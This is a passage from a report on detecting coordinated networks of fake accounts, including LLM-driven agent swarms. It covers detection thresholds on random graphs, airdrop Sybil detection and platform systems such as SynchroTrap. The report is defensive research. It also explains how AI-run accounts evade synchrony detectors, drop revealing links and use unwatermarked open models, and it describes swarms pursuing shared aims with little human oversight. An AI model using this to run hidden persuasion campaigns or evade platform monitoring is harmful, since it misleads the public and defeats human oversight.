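| Similarity of what two agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

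A shared goal was enough to produce most of the structure. Campaign agents that didn't know who their teammates were still directed 82% of their re-shares to them. Choosing authors at random would have given about 18%, since nine of the 49 other agents were teammates. Joint planning added little once agents knew their teammates, and Orlando and colleagues conclude that this awareness can produce nearly as much coordination as collective decisions.

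That conclusion is weaker than it seems. The main text says the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordination, but an appendix says the prompt naming the teammates also included explicit instructions to coordinate. The difference between the first two conditions could therefore come from the instructions as well as the names.

The network was also so small that the campaign agents could hardly avoid one another. Each agent received up to 100 recommended posts per round, half of them from accounts it didn't follow. On a platform with millions of users, agents that knew only their goal would come across one another much less often unless they all searched for the same hashtag. The researchers also acknowledge that the small network left little room for planning to make a difference, since about 67 of the 90 possible one-way links among the ten agents already existed in the first condition.

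Orlando and colleagues describe the re-sharing as synchronised, but their measure compares only which posts two agents re-shared, not when. According to the appendix, a random number generator governed the agents' choice of actions. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about timing.

The study's evidence about content is better. All 50 agents used the same LLM, so the model alone can't explain why the campaign agents' posts were so much more alike than the ordinary agents' posts. But the ordinary agents included both supporters and opponents of the campaign's message. A comparison with the supporters alone would have been fairer, since they also had reason to agree with one another. The campaign agents had no instructions to hide their coordination, and in joint planning sessions they suggested using shared phrases and promoting one another's posts, two tactics that also expose campaigns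 run by people.

### Generated networks and a forum of AI agents

The links in a simulated network may come from a rule rather than from the LLM. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) generated 45,745 accounts and 77,037 tweets about a fictional song contest. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the tweets, but a fixed rule determined which accounts interacted, favouring those in the same community or with the same message.

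The accounts formed separate star-shaped clusters, like the links around a typical real bot and unlike the more tangled links around a typical human. But the measurements matched neither. The average degree, scaled by network size, was about 0.000001 for the generated accounts, compared with 0.15 for real bots and 0.16 for humans. Ng and Carley attribute much of this to the rule. When they instead sent 30% of interactions to a community leader and 10% to random accounts, the network looked more like a real one, although the measurements still differed. Bu and colleagues got a more human-like follow graph by training the LLM itself to form links.

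The generated accounts also used 1.93 hashtags per post, compared with 0.54 for real bots and 0.49 for humans. They used hardly any emotional words. But the researchers had asked the model to include hashtags from a common pool, and adding examples to the prompt brought most of the language measures they tested closer to real values.

Moltbook, a forum built mainly for AI agents, is a large network that no researcher designed. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 38,830 agents that had written posts and 18,285 that had written comments by 8 February. Even if no agent did both, fewer than 4% of the reported sign-ups had posted or commented. The agents that commented had written about 100 comments each on average.

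Researchers turn this activity into a graph by drawing an edge from each agent to the author of the post or comment it answered (*The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026). *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of edges grew with the number of agents at a rate similar to that in human networks. Conversations centred on a few agents with many links, called hubs. The network's structure also differed significantly from randomised versions, so differences in how active agents were did not explain it.

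*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* looked at the graph day by day and found no agents that stayed at its centre. Both findings can be true if different agents become hubs on different days. A single snapshot of a network of LLM-driven accounts could then look much like a human network, even though the two would change differently over time.

However, Moltbook is a poor stand-in for a hidden campaign, because its agents don't pretend to be human and have no known common aim. It also may not show what agents do without coordination. *Let There Be Claws* considers whether Moltbook's structure came from the agents' own interactions or from central promotion and outside coordination.

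### Do shared aims leave traces?

Schroeder and colleagues warned about AI swarms in *Science* in January 2026, according to UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). They define a swarm as agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied words, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. The commercial service from 2025 came close to this, but Anthropic describes it as only semi-autonomous. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* concluded that the components were emerging but that nobody had yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

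Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms can evade synchrony detectors, but they expect monitoring to find unusual patterns of coordination, which they call "imperfect fingerprints". To support this, they cite Pacheco and colleagues, whose case studies predate LLM-driven accounts.

Menczer, one of the co-authors, is more confident. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*, he argues that agents with a common objective often reveal themselves through "timing, network movement and narrative trajectory", even if they look different from one another. He says such patterns are unlikely to occur naturally and that his laboratory is developing methods to detect them. The article gives no measurements to support the claim, and the evidence is stronger for some of the three signals than for others.

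The evidence is strongest for shared narratives. Comparing posts by meaning exposed the reworded Telegram campaigns, except those that made their point only once a day. The campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation also wrote unusually similar posts.

An LLM may add repetition of its own. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) studied accounts on Chirper, a social network for LLM-driven accounts, and found that an account's posts were more alike than those of a human or an older kind of bot. The posts also tended to reuse keywords from the account's profile description. This repetition would help to connect two accounts only if their profiles were also similar.

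Timing is less reliable. It helped expose the French network, but the Telegram synchrony detector failed once the posts were spread out. Neither fox8 nor the simulation by Orlando and colleagues includes a measure of how closely the accounts' actions coincided. Timing is also weak evidence of a shared aim, since an operator can change the schedule without changing the message.

Menczer presumably uses "network movement" to mean how links and interactions change over time. Fox8's dense follow links and frequent replies are evidence of structure among accounts that used an LLM, but they come from a snapshot of the network, and the operator didn't need those links to promote the websites. The service in which Claude chose the accounts' actions would be a better test, but Anthropic has published no comparable figures for it.

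To show that a pattern is unlikely to occur naturally, researchers must also compare the accounts with genuine people who share an interest or a cause. Yang and Menczer compared the accounts' replies and retweets with those of other accounts that had discussed AI. Those people were not campaigning for anything, so the comparison doesn't show how an organised group of supporters would score.

Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated swarms, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions. But the network generated by Ng and Carley shows that the results may reflect the simulation's rules rather than how real swarms behave. Platforms could also test their graph methods on accounts that AI companies identify from conversations with their models. Those companies can identify accounts that made no mistakes in public, so the test would include some operations that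 were careful on the platform.

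## How few links can a hidden group have and still be found?

A test on accounts with known operators shows whether a detector found a group, but not whether a better detector could have found a group it missed. Mathematicians and statisticians have studied that question on random graphs, where they can calculate how many extra links a group's members need before any method can detect them.

### Two groups of equal size

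The usual starting point is the stochastic block model. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) describes it as a generalisation of the classic random graph, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. The block model assigns each node to a group at random, then links two nodes with one probability if they are in the same group and another, usually lower, probability if they aren't. An analyst sees only the links and has to infer the groups from them.

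Suppose n accounts fall into two groups of about equal size, and the probability of a link is a/n within a group and b/n between the groups. An account then has an average of a/2 links to its own group and b/2 to the other. The analyst can detect the groups if

(a − b)² > 2(a + b)

Below this threshold no method can detect the groups, however much computing time it uses. Physicists predicted the threshold in 2011 with a non-rigorous argument, and mathematicians later proved it, as Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018) recount in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*. Detecting the groups here means doing better than guessing. Because the two groups are interchangeable, an analyst can at best divide the accounts into two sets with different mixes of the groups, according to *Detection in the stochastic block model with multiple clusters* (2015).

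With a = 8 and b = 2, an account has on average four links to its own group and one to the other. The left side is 36 and the right side is 20, so detection is possible. With a = 7 and b = 3, the averages are 3.5 and 1.5. The left side is 16 and the right side is still 20, so the groups are undetectable, even though 70% of all links are within a group.

Dividing both sides by 4 and taking square roots explains the difference:

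(a − b)/2 > √((a + b)/2)

The left side is how many more links an account has, on average, to its own group than to the other. The right side is the standard deviation of that surplus, or how much it typically varies by chance. In the first case the surplus is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.2. In the second the surplus drops to 2 and the standard deviation stays the same.

### One small group in a large network

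A network of fake accounts is usually a tiny part of a platform rather than half of it. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, study a block model with one hidden group of K accounts among n. Two members have a link with probability p, and any other pair with a lower probability q. The difficulty of finding the group depends mainly on

λ = K²(p − q)² / ((n − K)q)

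Each member has K(p − q) extra links because of the group. When the group is small, (n − K)q is close to the ordinary degree, the average number of links for an account outside the group. So λ is roughly the square of the number of extra links per member, divided by the ordinary degree. If the ordinary degree is 100, the degrees of individual accounts typically vary around it by about √100 = 10, so λ again compares a surplus of links with chance variation.

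Hajek and colleagues analyse two fast methods. Belief propagation gives every account a score for how likely it is to be a member and updates the scores in rounds. If s is the current probability that a neighbour is a member, that neighbour adds

ln(1 + (p/q − 1) × s)

to the account's score. A certain member adds ln(p/q), and a certain outsider adds nothing. The method then subtracts K(p − q) from each total, which corrects for the links that a real member would be expected to have. When an account passes its score to a neighbour, it leaves out whatever came from that neighbour, so that nobody's evidence returns to them as an echo. After a few rounds the analyst picks the K accounts with the highest scores. Stopping after the first round would amount to picking the accounts with the most links.

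Belief propagation finds almost the whole group if λ is above 1/e, or about 0.37. The threshold comes from the growth of b, which measures how informative the neighbours' scores are. It starts at about 1, and each round changes it to about e^(λb). If λ is 0.5, b rises to 1.6, 2.3, 3.1, 4.8 and 10.9, and then passes 200. If λ is 0.04, b stays at 1.04. If λ is 1/e or less, b never exceeds e (about 2.7), however many rounds the method runs.

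A member's score then averages λb/2, which is at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most about 1. If one account in 1,000 is a member, an account's score has to reach 6.9 before it is more likely than not to be a member, and almost no member scores that high. Hajek and colleagues prove that when λ is below the threshold, no method that judges an account only by its surroundings in the graph does better than ignoring the graph.

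Spectral methods repeatedly replace each account's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, less a correction for the average. After many rounds, the scores reflect the dominant pattern of the graph. In the version that Hajek and colleagues analyse, each round multiplies the gap between members' and outsiders' scores by √λ while the noise stays about the same, so the gap grows only if λ is above 1.

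### A thousand accounts among a million

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts with about 100 links each, and 1,000 of the accounts belong to one hidden network. An ordinary account has on average 0.1 links to members. If each member has two more links to other members than an ordinary account does, λ is 2²/100 = 0.04, about a ninth of the minimum for belief propagation to work. The thresholds for this network are as follows.

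| Extra links per member | λ | Method that could find the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | None |
| 4.7 | 0.22 | An unlimited search |
| 6.1 | 0.37 | Belief propagation |
| 10 | 1 | Spectral methods |

Counting each account's links would reveal the group only if its members had a much larger surplus. With 30 extra links each, half the members would have more than 130 links, but so would over 1,000 innocent accounts.

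The second row is the information-theoretic limit, below which the links don't contain enough evidence for any method. The same three researchers derived it in *Information Limits for Recovering a Hidden Community* (2015). An analyst can identify nearly all the members if

K × d(p‖q) > 2 ln(n/K)

where d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the average evidence that one pair of members provides. The right side reflects the number of groups the analyst has to choose between. The logarithm of that number is, to a first approximation, K × ln(n/K), so each member has to provide ln(1,000) = 6.9 units of evidence. The factor of 2 is there because two members share every pair.

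With two extra links per member, p is 21 times q and the left side is about 2.1 × ln 21 − 2 = 4.4, or 2.2 units per member. That is less than a third of the 6.9 required, so no algorithm can detect the group from its links, however fast the computer.

Between 4.7 and 6.1 extra links, the group is detectable in principle, but the known way to find it is to compare possible groups of 1,000 accounts, which would take far too long. Sohn and Wein (2025), in *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials*, give evidence that no fast algorithm would work in this range. They study methods that can be written as polynomials in the links, with a limit on how many links each term may combine. This class appears broad enough to match the best known fast algorithms for problems of this kind. For groups that are a small share of the network but much larger than √n, they prove that these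 polynomials do essentially no better than guessing below the same threshold of 1/e and succeed above it. They don't expect to prove the result for all fast algorithms, since that would also settle whether P equals NP.

The largest component of Sybils on Renren had 63,541 accounts, which averaged 4.2 links to one another and 155 to genuine users. If genuine users also had about 155 friends, the left side of the formula would be 12.6, below the 15.1 on the right side for 120 million users. The component was therefore probably undetectable from friendships alone, so poor design was probably not the only reason Sybil defences failed on accounts of this kind.

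λ does not contain the size of the group except through the number of extra links. A larger network of accounts therefore doesn't need more links per member to reach the belief propagation threshold. What matters is how crowded the graph is. If ordinary accounts had 400 links instead of 100, members would need 12 extra links instead of 6. Leaving popular items out of a co-action network helps because it lowers the ordinary degree.

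### Adding what the accounts look like

Platforms also know an account's profile, posts and history. Deshpande and colleagues added such features to the block model with two equal groups to create the contextual block model. Each account has a list of numbers, which is shifted slightly in some unknown direction for one group and in the opposite direction for the other. The shift can be much too small to notice in any single account.

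If μ is the strength of the shift and γ is the number of accounts per feature, an analyst can detect the groups when

(a − b)² / (2(a + b)) + μ²/γ > 1

The first term is the earlier two-group threshold, written as a fraction, and the second is the contribution of the features. Deshpande and colleagues proved the formula for graphs where accounts have many links, and *Contextual Stochastic Block Model* (2020) proved it for sparse graphs.

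The undetectable groups with a = 7 and b = 3 have a first term of 16/20 = 0.8. If there are four accounts for every feature, γ is 4, and the features alone would reveal the groups only if μ were above 2. A shift of μ = 1.1 contributes 1.21/4, or about 0.3. This brings the total to about 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so the links and features together can reveal groups that neither could reveal alone.

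We can add the two terms because the model assumes that an account's features and links are independent once we know its group. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of political blogs, whose links to one another and choice of words are separate evidence of their political leaning. *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models* (2026) extends the analysis to features combined with several networks of the same people, such as their Facebook and LinkedIn connections. A platform that records follows, replies and shared links similarly has several networks of the same accounts.

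If an LLM writes text and profiles that are indistinguishable from those of genuine users, μ is 0 and the second term vanishes. The threshold is again the one for links alone, so the groups with a = 7 and b = 3 cannot be detected. The links still provide the same evidence, but the text can no longer compensate when they are too weak.

*Recovering a Single Community with Side Information* (Saad and Nosratinia, 2018) finds a similar sum for a single small group. The evidence from each member's features and its share of the links must still add up to ln(n/K) units. In the example with a million accounts, two extra links provide 2.2 of the 6.9 units, so the features must provide the other 4.7.

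Suppose half the members and a tenth of ordinary accounts have some trait, such as an incomplete profile. Each such trait provides 0.51 units on average. An analyst would need ten independent traits of this strength to find the group, compared with 14 if the group had no extra links. If the operator's LLM completes every profile convincingly, the traits provide nothing and the 4.7 units must come from other evidence.

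Features also help belief propagation. Saad and Nosratinia show that they lower its threshold from 1/e to 1/(Λe). Λ is the average, over members, of how many times likelier their features are for a member than for an outsider. It is 1 if the features don't distinguish members from outsiders, and 2.8 for the trait in the example. In their simulated graphs of 10,000 accounts with a hidden group of 100, belief propagation still made many errors when λ was 0.04, unless the features were strong enough to lower the threshold. When λ was 3.2, errors were rare.

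Another kind of outside evidence is a partial list of members, for instance from an AI company that recognised some of the accounts in its own logs. Kadavankandy, Avrachenkov and colleagues prove in *The Power of Side-information in Subgraph Detection* (2016) that knowing any fixed share of the group removes the 1/e barrier for belief propagation. The share of misclassified accounts then tends to zero for every positive λ as the graph and its number of links grow and the group becomes a smaller part of the graph.

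The benefit is smaller on a network of realistic size. Suppose the analyst in the example knows 100 of the 1,000 members, and each member has two extra links. About 170 of the other 900 members have a link to a known member, but so do about 9,900 innocent accounts. Limiting the suspects to accounts with such a link raises the share of members among them from 0.09% to 1.7%. That would help an investigator choose which accounts to examine first, but it wouldn't justify suspending any of them.

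### Where the model departs from real networks

All these thresholds describe what happens as a network grows without limit. Hajek and colleagues prove their belief propagation result for groups whose size K grows nearly as fast as the network size n, and for a bounded ratio of p to q. The example lies outside the range that the proofs cover, because its group of 1,000 among a million is only √n, and p is 62 times q at the belief propagation threshold.

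The formulas can also contradict one another at this size. With the one trait described above, belief propagation's threshold drops from 6.1 extra links to 3.6, while the information limit drops only from 4.7 to 4.4. A fast method can't outperform a limit on all methods, so at least one of these numbers is wrong for a million accounts. The formulas give reasonable rough estimates but can't be relied on to within a link or two.

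For groups with fewer than √n members, there may be no sharp threshold. Sohn and Wein expect a gradual trade-off between the strength of the group and the computing time needed to find it. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (2026) finds a similar divide at √n for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join three or more nodes, as when several accounts share a page. *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model* (2014) also reports that detection fails less abruptly in sparse networks than in dense ones. A platform's chance of finding a small group is therefore likely to fall gradually as links become scarcer, with no clear cutoff.

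The analysis also gives the detector advantages that a platform wouldn't have. It assumes that the analyst knows K, p and q, and that members have more links in total than other accounts, a surplus that belief propagation uses. If members had only as many links as everyone else, the threshold for fast methods might be λ = 1 instead of 1/e. Hajek and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule this out. Accounts that an operator hijacks at random, as in the "perfect attack" on Sybil defences, have no extra links to one another, so λ is 0.

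In the model, ordinary accounts all have roughly the same number of links, but on a real platform some have ten and others have millions, so a difference of six links in an account's total is meaningless. Popular accounts also distort spectral methods, because a popular account's score comes back to it from every neighbour and grows with each round. Hajek and colleagues avoid this by not returning a score to the account that sent it, as in belief propagation.

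The most serious difference is that real networks contain many genuine groups. The fox8 accounts averaged about 27 link endpoints each within the botnet and 187 outside it. If ordinary accounts also had about 187, λ would be 27²/187, or 3.9, which is far above both thresholds, although Sybil defences would have missed the botnet. But a school year or a fan club whose members had 27 links to one another would have the same λ. In the block model the hidden group is the only dense spot in the graph, so finding a dense spot means finding the group, but on a real platform the dense spot could be a genuine group.

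The thresholds assume that links form independently at random, whereas FRAUDAR's bound applies to any graph. Real platforms have genuine communities and popular accounts, which make a hidden group harder to find than in the model. A group well below the model's information limit is therefore unlikely to be detectable from the same links on a real platform, so the thresholds are more useful for ruling out detection than for guaranteeing it.

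## Which links are hard for an operator of fake accounts to avoid?

A hidden group becomes harder to find each time its members drop a link, so the operator gains by dropping any link that serves no purpose. Over time, a detector can rely only on links that the operator needs for its aim or that cost extra money on every account to avoid.

### What each kind of link costs

Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and some sellers charge to receive these codes for people who want many accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The suppliers include "SIM farms", which mass-produce fake accounts, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

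Average prices for verification codes range from $0.08 for Facebook to $1.02 for WhatsApp, with X at $0.10 and Telegram at $0.89, according to *What does a bot army cost?*, a report by the Swiss news site bluewin. Codes for 1,000 X accounts cost about $100. Telegram and WhatsApp can show a user's phone number to others, so buyers may be paying more for a number that looks plausible.

Operators can also buy activity cheaply. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like, probably in part because it needs text, which an LLM can now supply.

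| Link | Cost of forming one with a genuine user | Cost of avoiding one among the operator's own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless the operator sells followers |
| Reply | A little text | Nothing |
| Accepted friend request | The other person's consent | Nothing, if enough genuine users accept |
| Payment | Money, and usually a bank account | High for theft, low for persuasion |
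| Phone contact | The other person has to call, answer or save the number | Low, unless the accounts need to call one another |
| Sign-up details | Not applicable | A separate phone number and email address for each account |
| Device or internet address | Not applicable | Separate equipment and connections for as long as the accounts are active |

Shared devices and IP addresses are the hardest links for an operator to avoid without paying more, because an account needs a device and a connection every time it logs in, whereas a phone number is bought only once. Outside researchers work mostly with follows and replies because those are the links they can see, but these are among the easiest to avoid.

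### Why stolen money has to converge

A thief gains nothing from stolen money until he can spend it. In the scatter-gather pattern, $45,000 in stolen money passes through nine intermediaries to a collecting account. More intermediaries or longer delays would make the pattern harder to detect, but if the intermediaries keep a tenth as their fee, the remaining $40,500 still has to reach the thief by some route. A single bank may not see this happen, because the money can leave its records as cash, cryptocurrency or a transfer to another bank.

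A persuasion campaign has no such total to collect. It succeeds when readers change their opinions or votes, and they don't have to send the operator anything.

Whether fake accounts share a destination depends much more on the operator's aim than on the software. If LLM-driven accounts sell something or run a scam, their victims have to pay someone or visit a website, so the accounts have a common destination, as the fox8 accounts did.

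In a persuasion campaign, money flows mainly from a sponsor to suppliers. The operator may buy advertisements, paid subscriptions, ready-made accounts and access to an LLM. These payments seldom produce the patterns that banks look for. In a transaction graph, the operator is one of thousands of customers who each make a few small purchases from the same businesses. FRAUDAR would give these payments little weight because their recipients are so popular.

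Payments are more useful when a company can match them to accounts. If one bank card pays for advertisements on 20 pages, the advertising platform can link those pages. A card that pays for several subscriptions also links the subscribers. But each company sees only its own sales. An AI company knows who pays for its model but usually not where the text its model writes ends up, although operators sometimes reveal this in their requests.

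Sellers of ready-made accounts know which ones went to the same buyer but have little reason to tell the platform. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one shop that sold accounts for advertising on Google at prices from £5 to €300. Bought accounts make advertising payments weaker evidence, because the billing details may belong to someone other than the campaign's sponsor.

### Cryptocurrency wallets with a common funder

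Payment links can reveal a lot when an operator does need them, as in the cryptocurrency giveaways known as airdrops. A project gives new tokens to people who have used its service, and someone with 100 wallets can try to claim 100 shares. Opening a wallet costs almost nothing, but each wallet needs a little currency to pay the network's transaction fee, called gas. Someone has to send it that currency, and the transfer appears in a public record.

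Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, looked for wallets that received tokens from the same source and then behaved alike. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, later measured how common this pattern was in 150 groups of wallets, 3,551 wallets in total, that users had reported to Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains.

| Pattern in the Hop groups | Groups, out of 150 |
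|---|---|
| One wallet funded more than 80% of the others | 83 |
| One wallet funded all the others | 61 |
| One wallet received money from more than 80% of the others | 46 |
| One wallet received money from all the others | 31 |

Common funding was thus easier to see than common collection. But Hop had disqualified these groups, so they had no rewards to collect, and the common receivers presumably gathered working money. The figures probably also overstate how often a common funder would expose an unreported group, because organisers treat common funding as strong evidence when they check reports.

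Hop's rules created another link. A wallet qualified if it made at least two transfers between blockchains, worth at least $1,000 in total. Using separate money to qualify 24 wallets, about the average group size, could tie up as much as $24,000. Passing the same money from wallet to wallet needs far less, but it joins the wallets in a chain. Luo and colleagues identified such chains by transfers of nearly equal value within 30 minutes of each other. In 74 of the 150 groups, more than half the wallets took part in them.

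The cryptocurrency exchange Binance used similar evidence in a detector. In *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 193,701 addresses from one of its airdrops, 23,240 of them labelled as Sybils. For each address, they traced payments up to two steps back and two steps forward. They then classified the addresses with boosted decision trees, using summaries of the payment amounts and numbers of links, along with the times when each address first received gas, first made a transaction and first joined the promotion.

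The model had 94% precision and 92% recall. A similar model that used only each address's own features had 78% precision and 72% recall, though part of the gap may come from a different choice of features. Funding often formed a star around one wallet, but in other groups it formed chains or trees.

Binance had found the Sybils through manual analysis and clustering, then taken back their rewards and considered appeals. It counted an address as a Sybil if the owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. The model may therefore have partly learned to reproduce the clustering, and some owners who never appealed may have been innocent. Sybils also made up a high share of the dataset, at 12%. The model's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of honest addresses. At that rate, its precision would drop to about 11% if only one address in 1,000 were a Sybil.

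Funding links weaken when the money passes through an exchange or a program that pays many wallets at once. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, therefore compare what wallets do. They turn each wallet's history into a string of symbols that record the gaps between transactions and the kinds of action taken. If one script produced two histories, a compression program can store them together in little more space than it needs for one. The distance between histories x and y is

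(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size. If two histories take 1,000 bytes each and 1,200 together, the distance is 0.2. If they take 1,900 together, it is 0.9.

After Bartnicki and Chudziak removed contracts that revealed a wallet's type, a random pair of Sybils was more alike than a random pair of ordinary users about 84% of the time. The pairs included Sybils from different operators, so the result suggests that Sybils use similar scripts in general, and is weaker evidence that two particular wallets share an owner. An LLM that chose each wallet's actions afresh might also produce less repetition than a script.

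LayerZero, another service that connects blockchains, offered Sybil operators 15% of their intended tokens if they identified themselves within 14 days (Mitch, 2024, *Addressing Sybil Activity*). After that, they would get nothing, and anyone who reported them would receive 10%. When the offer ended, LayerZero published a preliminary list of 800,000 suspected addresses, 13% of about six million (Qureshi, *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*). Such an offer works only if the operator expects a payment that the organiser can withhold, which is seldom true of persuasion campaigns.

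Social media accounts don't need gas, the fee for blockchain transactions, so an operator can run 1,000 of them without sending any of them money. The nearest equivalent to a funding link is the login, because every account has to reach the platform from some device and some internet address.

### SynchroTrap and shared addresses

Platforms can build a graph from these records by linking accounts that used the same phone, browser or internet (IP) address. This graph has far fewer links than a follow graph because most people share a device with only a few others, so each extra link is more informative. The formula for the information limit on random graphs implies that a network of 1,000 accounts among a million needs about 4.7 extra links per member to be detectable if ordinary accounts have 100 links each, but only about two if they have one.

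*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, an early system for detecting such groups, which Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram. For each action, SynchroTrap records the account, the time and one thing that is hard for the operator to vary. This is the IP address for logins and photo uploads, and the target for page likes, follows and app installations.

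SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they have the same address or target and happen close together, for example within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, with each matched pair counted once. Suppose Cara and Dev each log in ten times in a week from one address, and eight of the logins match. Their similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. If Ada and Ben each log in five times from the same café and match once, their similarity is 1/(5 + 5 − 1), or 0.11. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, which Facebook keeps secret, and discards connected groups of fewer than about 200 accounts.

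In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Shared addresses revealed 350 of the campaigns and about a third of the accounts, while shared targets revealed the rest. Facebook's security staff checked random samples for each type of action and confirmed at least 99% of the detections. Facebook's other methods had found only about 12,000 of the 564,000 accounts that SynchroTrap caught through logins.

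Many of these accounts would have looked normal in the friendship graph. When Cao and colleagues ranked them with SybilRank, about 40% of those caught through logins were at the very bottom, where a Sybil defence should place fake accounts. Others were in the middle or even near the top.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can use one address undetected, even if the operator has an unlimited supply of accounts. But with their example settings of hour-long windows over a week, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts. In practice, operators are limited by the cost of more addresses and by customers' deadlines, which force a seller's accounts to act at similar times. A persuasion campaign may have no such deadline.

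### Deep Entity Classification

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) presents Facebook's later system, which ignores an account's own features and uses those of the users and other entities connected to it. Operators can easily change an account's own age or number of friend requests, but it is harder for them to control the same facts about all its friends. The system summarises the features of connected users, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses, up to two steps away, in more than 20,000 numbers. If a script registered a batch of accounts from one IP address, the summary of the other accounts at that address reveals the batch.

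The system uses fixed averages, percentiles and similar measures, much as XGB-Graph does. A neural network trained on more than 30 million rough labels from user reports and simple rules condenses these measures. Boosted trees trained on 240,000 human-checked accounts then make the final decision. This reduces the need for confirmed cases, which are scarce for covert campaigns.

Xu and colleagues tested it on accounts that Facebook's early checks had missed. At 95% precision, it caught half of the abusive ones, while a model that used only each account's own behaviour never reached that precision. In regular use, precision stayed above 97% for a month. They estimated that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive, 27% below the 5.2% expected without the system.

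They saw no sign that operators had adapted, although a month is a short time to look. The system was also weaker on accounts with few connections. Xu and colleagues argue that such accounts do less harm. This is plausible for spam that spreads through friends, but less clear for LLM-driven accounts that reply to strangers' popular posts, since they can reach many readers without making friends.

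### Google's account-relatedness system

Google has applied the approach to AI-generated spam on video platforms. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues explain that generative AI can produce endless variations of the same video, so a filter that compares individual videos keeps missing them. Their system first groups accounts that one person or script probably controls, using infrastructure records, patterns in the use of Google's APIs, the timing of activity and traces of AI generation. Google doesn't disclose the exact signals.

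A second part, which includes an LLM, looks for mass-produced synthetic content. The system acts when a group of related channels posts similar synthetic content, so it is less likely to target a single person experimenting with AI video. It automatically removes channels with very high LLM scores, clears those with very low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Google's published accounts of the system give different measures of its performance:

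| Source | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Abstract by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) | 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels removed in six months |
| Abstract by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) | False positive rate below 0.05% and 74% automated triage, on 16,250 candidate channels a week |
| Full paper by Mathur and colleagues | Less than 1% of decisions overturned |

The removed clusters averaged only 2.6 channels, compared with SynchroTrap's minimum of about 200 accounts. Infrastructure records can therefore expose groups far too small for methods that search follow graphs to detect, although Google also required evidence from the videos.

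With a false positive rate below 0.05%, the system wrongly flagged at most eight of the 16,250 candidates in a week. The rate applies only to channels already under suspicion, so we can't use it to estimate the risk to channels in general. Automatically triaging 74% of candidates would leave about 4,200 a week for people to review.

The overturn rate probably understates the errors, because some wrongly removed owners never appeal or fail to persuade a reviewer. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* notes that even a 1% error rate across 50,000 clusters would affect 500 of them. The article also reports a criticism that legitimate media companies use shared templates, schedules and infrastructure too. These results concern spam, and *TrollMagnifier Detecting State Sponsored Troll Accounts on Reddit* describes troll accounts as harder to detect than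 fraud and spam accounts.

### Assumptions behind infrastructure links

Detectors that link accounts by IP address rely on accounts at the same address being related. Many internet providers now put large numbers of customers behind one address. According to Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, one address may represent hundreds or even thousands of people. In 2013, a few addresses each had more than 100,000 daily Facebook users. SynchroTrap reduced the problem by also requiring accounts to act at similar times, but sharing a heavily used address is still little evidence that two accounts are related.

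A second assumption is that whoever opened an account still controls it. Rented and hijacked accounts carry the real owner's device history, sign-up details and friendships, so they may share no infrastructure with the rest of a campaign. SynchroTrap caught many hijacked accounts. In a sample of accounts it caught installing malicious apps, 64% had been compromised by malware or by tricks that obtained the owner's password, though the percentages suggest the sample had only 14 accounts. It found these accounts because they all installed the same apps, a link that hijacked accounts would also lack if they spread an opinion without a common target.

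AI companies have no evidence to share if the operator runs an open model on private hardware. Mathur and colleagues note that malicious users often choose open models without watermarks or other safeguards. But the accounts still have to log in to the platform, so private hardware doesn't hide them.

### Privacy and outside scrutiny

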